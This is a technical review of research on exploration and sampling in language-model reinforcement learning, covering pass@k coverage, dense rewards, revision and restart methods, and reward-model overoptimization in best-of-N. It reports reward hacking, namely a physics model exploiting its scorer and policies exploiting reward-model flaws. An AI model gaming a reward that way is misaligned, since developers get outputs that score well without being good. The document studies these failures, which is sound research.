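
Training on easy problems reduced coverage on every test set, while training on hard ones roughly preserved it. The gains over the base model are too small to be much evidence of new ability, since a gain of 0.2 points on MATH-500 is one problem out of 500.

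When Nguyen and colleagues continued training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell because the model forgot easier problems, but pass@128 rose steadily on problems that the base model had never solved. Some of that rise could be chance, since a problem that the base model failed 128 times could still have a success rate of about 2 per cent, and new samples might solve it. Chance alone would not explain why training on the full dataset produced a much smaller gain.

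One explanation for the slow progress on hard problems is that reinforcement learning changes a model very little. A linear approximation around the starting parameters closely reproduced the outputs of models trained with reinforcement learning, with a KL divergence of about 0.04 to 0.13. For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, the divergences were 12.7 and 17.9. Those models had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, but it fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly reuses features the base model already has.

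Other evidence on hard problems is mixed. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* reports notable gains in pass@k from focusing training on problems whose solutions the base model assigns low probability. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) finds that training on a single hard problem mostly strengthened internal features linked to connecting phrases. Responses became longer but contained no more useful calculation. Hard problems seem to help only when the model solves them often enough for the reward to distinguish good reasoning from filler.

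### Rewarding partial progress

The mathematics and physics experiments above used a sparse reward, which depends only on the final answer. A dense reward also gives credit for partial progress, which can break one long search into several short ones.

Suppose a solution needs five steps and the policy gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. A complete solution appears in 0.24 per cent of draws, so a 95 per cent chance of finding one takes about 1,230 draws. If the reward credits each correct step, and training makes a step reliable once it has earned credit, the policy needs to find only one new step at a time. A 95 per cent chance of finding each step takes 9 draws, or 45 for all five.

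Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested both kinds of reward. In one task, the model had to produce an exact line from a film. With a sparse reward, the result depended heavily on how often the model produced the line before training:

| Model | Before training | Draws for a 95% chance | After training, sparse reward |
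|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 84 | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | about 620 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | about 960 | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | – | 0.00% |

A dense reward based on edit distance from the target, counted here in characters, raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to nearly 50 per cent.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem, which it solved on 3.9 per cent of attempts before training. A sparse reward raised the success rate to 10 per cent, whereas a dense reward, in which a language model gave credit for each of five parts of the known solution, raised it to 92 per cent.

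Clay and colleagues present these results as evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model's pass@k. The AIME result does not show this, because the base model, with a 3.9 per cent success rate per draw, would have a 95 per cent chance of solving the problem within 75 draws. A harder test used a copy of the model they had trained to avoid the correct answer. It never gave that answer in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning and still never did afterwards, although the dense reward taught it to complete more intermediate steps.

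The experiment shows that a dense reward can make a rare success reliable when a sparse reward barely helps. It also shows why developers cannot always use one. The judge needed the parts of the solution in advance, and a reward for partial progress can leave a model short of the real goal. On the film line, a copy of the model that already produced the line fairly often did worse with edit distance than with the sparse reward, probably because near misses received almost as much reward as the exact line.

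### Building new steps from old ones

The strongest evidence that a sparse reward can add an ability comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a small language with rules for expanding each symbol into longer strings. They trained a model from scratch on examples that applied one rule at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to work back from a long string to the single symbol it came from.

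The model could use at most 256 tokens for its answer. An answer that applied one rule per step fit within this limit only at the lowest of five difficulty levels. At the higher levels, the model had to combine steps to solve the problems. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the model can turn "bae" directly into "a".

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the top two levels with 1,024 draws for each. All 32,768 draws failed, so its average success rate on these problems was probably below 0.01 per cent. After reinforcement learning on only the lower three levels, it could solve problems at the top two within 16 draws. RFT improved faster at first but then levelled off.

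Because the researchers knew every rule of the language, they could check each step. Valid combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered one-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. Reinforcement learning built the combined steps from abilities the model already had. When the original training data contained few contractions in a row, the model did not learn to combine them reliably, even if contractions were just as common overall.

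Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, after teaching it to simplify them one gate at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved circuits too long to simplify this way, even with 1,024 draws. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 draws each. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that neither stage of training had required.

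These gains need not conflict with Yang's results. Both studies found that reinforcement learning helps a model finish within a token limit. In Yang's physics run, the model did so partly by writing hesitation words such as "wait" and "actually" about half as often. In the artificial-language study, the model had to learn shorter methods. Yang's measure of reach could miss such an ability, because it counts only problems on which the base model finishes all its attempts. The base model in the artificial-language study was also given more attempts but no more tokens for each, so the comparison does not show whether it could have solved the problems with longer methods.

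### Which conditions separate the findings

The task matters most. The base models in Yang's study had already learned a lot of mathematics and reasoning, often from stronger models, and reinforcement learning mainly helped them use that knowledge. Abdulsalam and colleagues chose tasks where the model knew the individual steps but almost never combined them into a complete solution.

Qu describes this difference with two measurements of the base model: how often it produces a complete solution, and whether it can carry out each step when asked for that step alone. If the model does well on both, reinforcement learning can make existing solutions more reliable. If it can carry out the steps but rarely produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning may teach it to combine them. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

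Qu tested three small models and found that a model able to carry out every step could still fail to improve if it never sampled a complete solution during training, because it had no reward to learn from. A modest amount of supervised training on combining steps made complete solutions possible, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. The easier problems may have played a similar role for Abdulsalam and colleagues, since these problems made up 60 per cent of the reinforcement-learning prompts and let the model earn rewards before it had learned any shortcuts.

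Reward density affects how rare the first success can be. With a sparse reward, the policy has to find a complete solution, while a dense reward lets it find one part at a time. Clay and colleagues' results support this for a single problem with a known solution. But in Yang's physics experiments, where the scoring was less reliable, a model rewarded for setting up problems correctly learned to exploit the scorer, and Yang could not measure the effect on its physics.

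Longer training helps only if the policy earns some reward along the way. The combined steps in the artificial language took thousands of iterations to become common, so a run of 60 updates, like Yang's, could easily end before such a change appeared. But across 16 of the released models, the number of training steps barely correlated with reach. Step counts are hard to compare between studies because the models, tasks and batch sizes differ.

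A developer can make Qu's two measurements before sampling more. If the model occasionally succeeds on a prompt, more draws or repeated visits to that prompt are worth trying. If hundreds of draws all fail even though the model can do each step separately, partial credit or easier combinations of the same steps are likely to be a better use of compute.

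## Guided and sequential alternatives to independent sampling

Independent sampling doesn't use information from earlier draws. After eight responses, a developer can see which one scored best, which approaches recur and roughly where the failed attempts went wrong. Guided sampling uses some of this information to shape later draws. It is worthwhile only if those draws are better than what the same amount of independent sampling would have produced.

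### Revising the best draft

The most direct rival to best-of-N is Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling (PRS), which Ye and Ng (2024) introduced in *Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models*. With a budget of N responses, it works as follows:

1. The policy draws N/2 responses independently, and a reward model scores them.
2. The highest-scoring response becomes the draft.
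3. The policy can write feedback on the draft, though this step is optional.
4. The policy draws N/2 revisions, with the request, the draft and any feedback in its prompt.
5. The reward model scores the revisions, and the developer keeps the best of all N responses.

With N = 16, the eight scored responses to the question about a costly mistake would be the first half. Response 4 scored highest, so the policy might suggest that Response 4's draft message explain how the employee plans to fix the mistake, and then write eight new versions. The developer can also add a written preference to every prompt, such as a request for a short answer, or split the budget into more than two rounds.

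If rewards are normally distributed, the best of eight fresh draws scores 1.42 standard deviations above the mean on average. Revisions all start from the same text, so they may vary less. If their rewards were half as spread out, their average would have to be 0.71 of the fresh draws' standard deviations above the fresh draws' mean for the best of eight revisions to match the best of eight fresh draws.

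Ye and Ng compared PRS with ordinary best-of-N for answering requests. They left out the preference and the feedback, so the two methods differed only in revision. They used ArmoRM to choose the final response from 32 draws. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Length-controlled, random draws | Length-controlled, PRS | Raw, random draws | Raw, PRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.85% | 27.17% | 20.61% | 20.03% |
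| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.94% | 36.70% | 30.43% | 33.46% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 57.61% | 59.85% | 45.10% | 46.41% |

PRS led on every length-controlled comparison, but not on the raw win rate for Mistral or for Gemma with 16 draws (43.86 against 44.51 per cent). In those cases, its length-controlled lead probably came partly from shorter answers.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 requests, Llama-3.1-70B scored 72.2 per cent using PRS with 32 draws, compared with 68.2 per cent using random sampling. With 16 draws, the two methods scored 69.8 and 69.5. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, so much of the four-point lead could be due to chance. The results across models are more convincing. For five of the six models that Ye and Ng tested, PRS with 16 draws had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval than random sampling with 32.

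In a separate test of nine policies, splitting the budget evenly between drafts and revisions earned higher rewards than using the whole budget for either. A greedy method that revised the best response one step at a time often did worse than PRS because it explored too few drafts. Written feedback helped some models and not others. Tulu-2-13B-DPO's best revision beat its best first draft less than half the time. A second batch of independent samples would win about half the time, so revising gave this model no advantage over sampling again.

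### How much of the gain comes from revision

Ye and Ng also used PRS to make training data. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in three rounds. In each round, they sampled 16 responses to each of 10,000 new prompts and trained the model on the best response to each prompt. In the PRS run, each prompt came with its own written preference, such as a request for a concise answer, and the model also trained on successful revisions, which taught it to revise.

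A baseline called PRand separates the effect of the preferences from that of revision. It adds a preference to each training prompt in the same way but draws all 16 responses independently. The tests used a single preference, for informative, precise, creative, detailed, relevant and in-depth answers. GPT-4 judged the trained models against three opponents:

| Sampling for training | Preference in the test prompt | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | Against ChatGPT | Against GPT-4 |
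|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 80.4% | 49.8% | 23.4% |
| Random | Yes | 82.6% | 59.1% | 30.8% |
| PRand | Yes | 85.1% | 64.3% | 39.2% |
| PRS | Yes | 86.9% | 72.4% | 43.2% |

The gain from PRand to PRS comes from revision and makes up between a fifth and a little over a third of the total gain, depending on the opponent. The rest comes from the preferences, and part of it was achieved by adding a sentence to the test prompt, without any new training data. The comparisons with ChatGPT and GPT-4 used only 200 prompts, so the four-point gain against GPT-4 is uncertain.

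Random sampling without a preference stopped improving the model after one round, while PRand and PRS kept improving it through all three. Ye and Ng attribute this to the lower quality of the random samples. PRand differed from random sampling in that each prompt stated what kind of answer to give. Its draws were also independent, so independence cannot be the cause. The preference in the test prompt may have helped partly by making answers longer. Ye and Ng note that detailed answers do better on this kind of benchmark, and this older version of AlpacaEval does not correct for length.

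Adding a preference for safe responses to the test prompt cut the randomly trained model's rate of toxic output from 3.9 to 0.3 per cent. PRand and PRS both reached 0.2 per cent, so revision made no visible difference. Revision did help with summaries built around given keywords, raising the average ROUGE score from 28.35 with PRand to 29.02 with PRS.

Ye and Ng did not test PRS on reasoning tasks, where they acknowledge that a model may struggle to improve its own answers. They also warn that PRS may be vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model.

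### Restarting from inside a response

A long solution may go wrong only near the end. A developer can then keep its opening and sample new continuations instead of revising the whole response.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) show in *ExTra* that the benefit of restarting from an opening depends on choosing a good one. The average success rate over all openings, weighted by how often the policy writes each one, equals the success rate from scratch. Restarting from a random opening therefore does not raise the average success rate per attempt. Suppose half the openings are dead ends and the other half lead to a solution 4 per cent of the time. Sixteen fresh draws find a solution 28 per cent of the time. Sixteen continuations of one random opening do so only 24 per cent of the time, because half the time that opening is a dead end. Sixteen continuations of a good opening succeed 48 per cent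 of the time.

DEEP-GRPO, which Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026) present in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, begins with the usual eight responses from GRPO. For each failed response, it picks one restart point, called a pivot, with probability proportional to

r² × σ(w × r + b)

where r is the position as a fraction of the response. The first factor favours late positions, which fresh draws seldom reach. The second estimates the chance that at least one continuation from there will succeed, and the program fits w and b during training. In a sample of 636 failed responses, later positions were harder to recover from. Position alone was a modest guide, though. Given one recoverable and one unrecoverable position, it identified the recoverable one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 for guessing.

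The policy then samples eight continuations from the pivot. DEEP-GRPO weights each continuation against the other seven and updates the policy only on the new text. If it also trained on the shared opening, that opening would count eight times.

On school mathematics with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, DEEP-GRPO reached 67.7 per cent accuracy. Ordinary GRPO scored 64.1 per cent with eight draws, 65.9 with 16 and 66.2 with 64. The results with more draws are the fairer comparison, because three failures in a group of eight add 24 continuations. Coverage improved as well:

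| Responses per problem | Base model | GRPO | DEEP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.8% | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| 64 | 87.7% | 86.8% | 91.2% |
| 128 | 91.4% | 88.4% | 92.9% |

GRPO fell behind the base model at 64 responses, in line with Yue and colleagues' findings, while DEEP-GRPO stayed ahead even at 128.

Guo and colleagues also found that, for the same training time, eight continuations from one pivot worked better than four from each of two pivots. Restarting from correct responses as well as failed ones made training less efficient.

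With a 7-billion-parameter model, DEEP-GRPO averaged 54.0 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks. It beat a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO (51.4) on all five. Its lead over AttnRL, a tree-search method that scored 52.8, comes entirely from solving two more problems on a 30-problem AIME test.

### Tree search and the choice between depth and breadth

Tree search branches from several points and can branch again from the results. As Guo and colleagues describe, earlier methods such as ReST-MCTS and AlphaMath used it to produce solutions for supervised fine-tuning. Newer methods run it during reinforcement learning and differ in where they branch. TreeRL branches where the policy is uncertain about the next token, AttnRL at steps that receive high attention scores, and Tree-GRPO at random.

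Tree-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO on two tests in which an agent looks up facts to answer a question, by 42.4 to 39.0 and by 43.7 to 36.3. This is probably because comparing several continuations of the same opening shows which later steps affected the outcome. Tree-GRPO does not find better openings on average, since it branches at random.

Guo and colleagues saw the accuracy of tree methods fall late in training and suggest two causes. One is that these methods count shared openings repeatedly, which DEEP-GRPO avoids. The other is that the average reward mixes fresh responses with restarted ones, so it no longer measures how well the policy does on the prompt.

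Every continuation also takes a draw that could have gone to a new approach. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) analyse this choice between depth and breadth in *Know Thy Reasoner*. In their model, a search spends part of its budget on finding approaches and the rest on refining the best one. Depth wins if

share spent on finding approaches ≤ 1 − 1/R

R = log(1 − success rate of the best approach) / log(1 − average success rate)

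If the best approach succeeds 30 per cent of the time and an average draw 11 per cent, R is about 3, and the search can use up to two thirds of its budget to find approaches. If the policy uses the best approach in 20 per cent of its draws, the search needs 14 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, which is within two thirds of a budget of 32 draws but not of 16. If the policy uses it in only 2 per cent of draws, the search needs 149. The rule is rough, because it assumes that the search can recognise the best approach and doesn't count solutions found during the search.

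Choraria and colleagues therefore expected depth to suit models whose responses vary little, and breadth to suit base models, whose responses vary more. They tested eight models on 1,024 hard mathematics problems, with 16 draws per problem. Their search generated short openings, kept the six most distinct, and used the remaining ten draws for refinement. One version branched at tokens where the model was uncertain, while the other had the model criticise a failed attempt and try again. The table shows the share of problems solved. "RL" marks models trained by reinforcement learning with a verifier.

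| Model | Independent draws | Branching | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B base | 90.0% | 63.8% | 64.1% |
| Qwen-3 4B instruct | 91.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen-3 4B RL | 68.9% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B base | 85.1% | 90.7% | 88.3% |
| OLMo-3 7B instruct | 68.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo-3 7B RL | 72.0% | 83.0% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron-3 30B base | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Nemotron-3 30B instruct | 49.9% | 64.4% | 69.4% |

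Depth badly hurt two of the three base models and helped most of the other models. The third base model, OLMo, gained from both versions. The results also varied with how well each model scored under independent sampling. All five models that started below 86 per cent gained, while the three above 90 per cent got worse or barely changed. Direct measurements confirmed that base models gave more varied responses than instruct models in every family, but eight models are too few to separate the effect of variety from that of room for improvement. The Nemotron instruct model often ran out of tokens, which Choraria and colleagues say explains both its low starting score and its large gain.

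The branching search did not help in training. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen base model reached 16 per cent accuracy with it and 27 per cent without it. The post-trained version reached 59 per cent with the search and 61 per cent without it. Choraria and colleagues had not tuned the search for training, so it might do better with other settings.

DEEP-GRPO, by contrast, did well on a 7-billion-parameter base model. It keeps all eight independent draws and adds restarts to them, whereas Choraria and colleagues' search has a fixed budget, so its refinements leave room for fewer independent draws. Restarts and refinements appear safer when they add to independent sampling than when they replace part of it, provided the developer has enough compute for the extra draws.

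### Changing the prompt between draws

Draws can also differ because the policy sees different prompts. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) adds one of five fixed instructions to a mathematics problem. One example is to look for a symmetry that would reduce the number of cases. Each group of eight responses contains one response per instruction and three to the plain problem.

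Users will not supply these instructions, so the model has to learn to do without them. DAPO trains the policy with the instructions still in the prompt. At the same time, a second loss raises the probability of the correct responses given only the plain problem, which amounts to rejection-sampling fine-tuning with the instruction deleted. This second loss had to leave out wrong responses. In a single run that kept them, accuracy was 12.9 per cent below that of DAPO alone.

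The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, together with the base model's pass@256 on four of them.

| Qwen3 model and response limit | DAPO | With instructions | Base pass@256, plain | Base pass@256, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, 4,000 tokens | 24.4% | 25.6% | 51.2% | 54.4% |
| 1.7B, 8,000 tokens | 28.7% | 29.7% | – | – |
| 4B, 4,000 tokens | 36.1% | 34.5% | 63.3% | 55.8% |

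The smaller model's improvement of 1.2 points (5.0 per cent relative) at the shorter limit held across five training runs. Without the second loss, the improvement was about half a point and could have been due to chance. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse, although with three runs the 95 per cent interval ranged from a drop of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.8.

Dilkes and colleagues attribute the reversal to coverage. The instructions helped the smaller base model solve problems it otherwise missed, but the larger one solved nine fewer of the 120 problems with them. More than a fifth of the larger model's responses hit the token limit, so it may have needed a higher limit more than new ideas. Dilkes and colleagues suggest measuring coverage with and without the instructions before any training. This test takes little compute, but so far it has evidence from only two models.

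Rewording the problem is a smaller change than prescribing a strategy. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4-Turbo to write three new versions of each problem. The policy answered each of the four versions eight times, and the update treated the 32 responses as one group of answers to the original. This raised average pass@32 by 4.97 per cent for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and by 4.35 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter one.

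Those gains are relative to GRPO with eight draws per problem. A larger group helps even without rewording, because fewer groups contain only failures. At a pass rate of 5 per cent, 66 per cent of groups of eight contain only failures, compared with 19 per cent of groups of 32. The result at 4 billion parameters does not contradict Dilkes and colleagues, because they started from post-trained versions of the Qwen3 models and told them how to approach each problem.

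### Revising with the answer in view

None of these methods helps much if the policy almost never succeeds and cannot identify its errors. To help such a policy, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, show it an expert's answer when a response fails and have it revise its own attempt, keeping whatever was valid. They then train the policy on the revisions that pass a verifier, with only the original prompt as input.

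If a fresh response passes with probability Z and a revision repairs a failed one with probability q, the share of attempts that produce a training example is

Z + (1 − Z) × q

In Zhang and colleagues' two hardest tasks, reading clock faces and reordering pieces of a picture, revision corrected more than 56 per cent of failures. If each response has a 1 per cent chance of being correct, rejection sampling needs an average of 100 draws to get one correct response, while revision needs fewer than two attempts, each with at most one extra generation.

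Across three visual tasks and two model sizes, ReDraft raised accuracy by 56.9 points on average and lowered scores on tests of earlier abilities by 1.5 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the expert's own answers raised accuracy by 52.9 points but lowered scores on the earlier abilities by 16.6. Rejection sampling was practical only for counting objects, where it raised accuracy by about 1 point, compared with about 12 for ReDraft. ReDraft had an advantage in that comparison because it had expert answers to work from.

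The revised responses resemble text that the model would already write. The 3-billion-parameter model assigned tokens a geometric mean probability of about 62 per cent in revisions and 19 per cent in expert answers. Fine-tuning on revisions therefore requires smaller changes to the model, which is consistent with the better retention of earlier abilities.

A revision can also pass for the wrong reason. In the main experiments, the revision instructions included the correct answer, so the policy could copy it and adjust the reasoning to match. When Zhang and colleagues removed the answer from the instructions but still showed the expert's solution, the 3-billion-parameter model repaired at most 2.5 per cent of its failures, the 7-billion-parameter model repaired 17 to 19 per cent, and models with 32 billion parameters repaired nearly all of theirs. For small models, the developer can instead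 have a stronger model edit the failed response. This raised clock-reading accuracy to 85.8 per cent, compared with 76.4 per cent for fine-tuning on expert answers.

### Rewarding unusual responses

A developer can also leave the prompts alone and pay the policy for variety. Hu and colleagues add a novelty bonus to GRPO's weight for every correct response:

bonus = γ × (1 − highest similarity to another correct response)

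Similarity is computed from embeddings, and each response can be compared with others in its group or with responses from earlier visits to the prompt. At γ = 1, a correct response whose highest similarity is 0.9 gets a bonus of 0.1, and one whose highest similarity is 0.4 gets 0.6. Wrong responses get no bonus, so the policy isn't rewarded for original mistakes. When every response in a group is correct, GRPO's weights are all zero, so the whole update comes from the bonus.

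The paper's method, ExTra, combines the bonus with restarts. When every response to a prompt fails, ExTra restarts from the opening that the policy wrote with the least uncertainty. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Restarts only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
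| Both | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| Both, with γ = 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

The bonus produced most of the gain, and restarts on their own reduced coverage slightly. Too large a bonus was worse than none. Measuring novelty by counting new four-word sequences instead of comparing embeddings gave a pass@16 of only 68.2 per cent, perhaps because a paraphrase can then count as new when only its wording has changed. ExTra sampled about 6 per cent more prompts than GRPO and roughly a third as many as DAPO. On a second model the gains were smaller, at 1.0 and 2.6 points.

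The bonus relies on a verifier to exclude bad responses. For open-ended requests, a developer would have to set a reward threshold instead, and the policy could then receive bonuses for unusual responses that the reward model overrated.

Exploratory Sampling, from *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* by Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), encourages variety while the policy is still writing. A small network learns, during generation, to predict the model's late internal states from its early ones. It predicts familiar material well and new material badly. The sampler then changes the token probabilities to

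new probability ∝ p^(1+β) / q^β

where p is the model's probability for a token and q is the probability implied by the small network's prediction. Suppose the model gives two tokens 60 and 40 per cent, and the small network expects 80 and 20. At β = 0.5, the new probabilities are about 48 and 52 per cent, so the less expected token becomes the likelier one. All responses in a batch train the same small network, so a path that one response has taken becomes less attractive to the others. The responses are no longer independent, yet none has to wait for another to finish, and the method slows generation by less than 5 per cent. Zeng and colleagues designed it for answering requests, where it improved pass@k.

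### What guidance costs

| Method | What later draws depend on | Rounds of sampling per prompt | Extra text during sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | Nothing | 1 | None |
| PRS | The best response so far | 2 or more | A draft and any feedback |
| DEEP-GRPO | The opening of a failed response | 2 | None beyond that opening |
| Varied instructions | Nothing | 1 | An instruction |
| ReDraft | A failed response | 2 | That response and an expert's answer |
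| Exploratory Sampling | All responses in the batch | 1 | None |

A second round cannot start until the first has finished and the scorer has graded it. This delay matters little when a developer builds a fixed dataset, because the hardware can work on other prompts in the meantime. In reinforcement learning, where each update may wait for the slowest response, the delay adds to training time. ExTra avoids it by putting its restarts into a later batch.

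The number of responses also doesn't reflect differences in their length. With 500-token answers, each PRS revision adds 500 input tokens, though software that stores the shared prompt can process them once for the whole batch. Feedback adds more text to generate. Restarts save tokens, since eight continuations from a point 70 per cent of the way through a response require generating about as many tokens as 2.4 full responses of the same length.

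Extra text in the prompt can also produce responses that the policy would rarely write without it. If the developer deletes that text and fine-tunes on the response, the policy has to learn a larger change from each example. ReDraft limits the size of this change by preserving most of the failed attempt. Dilkes and colleagues needed a separate loss to transfer the new behaviour to the plain prompt.

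Finally, the mathematics of best-of-N no longer applies. Best-of-32 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response to at most 32 in a million. If the policy writes that same response in one revision out of ten, 16 revisions will include it 81 per cent of the time. The KL formula and the win rate of N/(N + 1) fail for the same reason, so developers have to estimate how far PRS has moved from the reference policy some other way. In best-of-N, the N-fold limit also applies to rare flaws that the reward model scores highly. Revision has no such limit, and a flaw in the draft can pass into every response that follows.

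## When the reward model is wrong

A response can win best-of-N because it is good or because the reward model has overrated it. Suppose response 4 in the running example, which scored 2.1, has a true quality of 0.9 and an error of 1.2, while response 1, which scored 1.2, has a true quality of 1.3 and an error of −0.1. Best-of-8 then keeps response 4, the worse of the two. Even if the errors average zero over all draws, they average above zero among the winners, because a positive error helps a response win.

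If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 responses scores 2.50 on average, of which 1.25 comes from quality and 1.25 from error. With a perfect reward model, the selected response would have an average quality of 1.77. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that, for normal errors in general, the share of the score gain that comes from quality equals the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error.

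### Light and heavy tails

With normal errors, selection wastes effort but never does harm. A different kind of error can reverse the gains. The table compares normal errors with the earlier example, in which 1 per cent of responses have a flaw that makes the reward model rank them above all others. In that example, the reward model is otherwise perfect and the flawed responses are of average quality.

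| N | Average quality, normal errors | Average quality, rare flaw | Winners with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 15% |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.23 | 47% |
| 256 | 2.00 | 0.22 | 92% |

The reward model with the rare flaw orders 99 per cent of random pairs correctly, while the one with normal errors orders only 75 per cent correctly. At N = 256 the more accurate model gives much worse results, because nearly all its mistakes are at the top of the ranking.

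The rare flaw is an extreme case of heavy-tailed error, in which the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. An extreme score usually requires both good quality and a lucky error when errors are light-tailed, but when they are heavy-tailed, it more likely comes from one huge error, which is no evidence of quality.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens as N grows if quality has a ceiling and the reward model's errors are independent of quality. If a quarter of responses are good, with a quality of 1, and the rest have a quality of 0, then with normal errors the share of selected responses that are good approaches 100 per cent. With errors from a Laplace distribution of scale 1, whose tails fall exponentially, the share levels off at 48 per cent. With heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to 25 per cent, the same as picking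 at random. Even with normal errors, the share can fall below 25 per cent if the errors are largest on poor responses, because those responses then get the highest scores. In one simulation of this kind, a reward model that ordered 83 per cent of pairs correctly still gave worse results at large N.

The evidence on real reward models is fairly reassuring, with one exception. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

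Gui, Shao and colleagues measured correctness instead of the shape of the scores. They took 32 responses per prompt on five tasks with checkable answers and ranked them with 13 reward models. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. The other six were all in code generation. Eurus did best at N = 2 and lost 5.9 points of accuracy by N = 32. A 7-billion-parameter Starling model reduced code accuracy at every N above 1, and by 16.5 points at N = 32, even though its scores on ordinary text were well behaved.

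Best-of-N has some built-in protection against reward model errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that when these errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy while being no better than it, by very occasionally producing a response that the reward model vastly overrates. Best-of-N cannot raise the probability of such responses in the same way, because it makes any response at most N times as likely as it is under the reference policy. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of reward distributions, the reward under best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N.

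### How the errors get into the training data

Selecting responses by reward can amplify a small bias, such as one toward longer responses. Suppose reward and length are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, and response length has a standard deviation of 100 words. The best of 16 responses is then, on average, 0.3 × 1.77 standard deviations longer than the mean, or about 53 words. In a best-worst pair, the chosen response averages about 106 words more than the rejected one. Some of the extra length may be useful detail, but neither SFT nor DPO separates that from padding that the reward model scored highly.

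Several groups have measured this effect. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), the share of winning responses with bold text or lists rose with N, and usually rose further when the reward model's training data favoured such formatting. *RRM* (2024) traces the preference for length to the comparisons used to train the reward model, in which the chosen responses were longer on average. Responses were longer with this reward model than with one trained on more balanced data, whether they came from best-of-8, best-of-64 or a policy trained with DPO.

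When a developer uses best-of-N only to answer requests, replacing a reward model that favors long responses removes that bias from the next answer. Training on the selected responses teaches the policy itself to write longer ones, so the next round of sampling produces fewer concise responses for a better reward model to pick.

DPO can over-optimise even though it uses no separate reward model in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge quality and found the same rise and fall when the policy moved further from the reference model. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, so excess length was not the only fault the policy had learned.

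### The curves of 2022 and their successor

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure over-optimisation without paying for huge numbers of human judgments. They let a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

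best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), or about 1,400 draws, with a gold score of 1.25. Best-of-16 would reach 0.99, and going to 60,000 draws would lower the score to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at N = 60,000.

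Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, so the same KL limit does not make the two methods equally safe. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early. The gold score also fell while the proxy score was still rising, which independent normal errors cannot produce.

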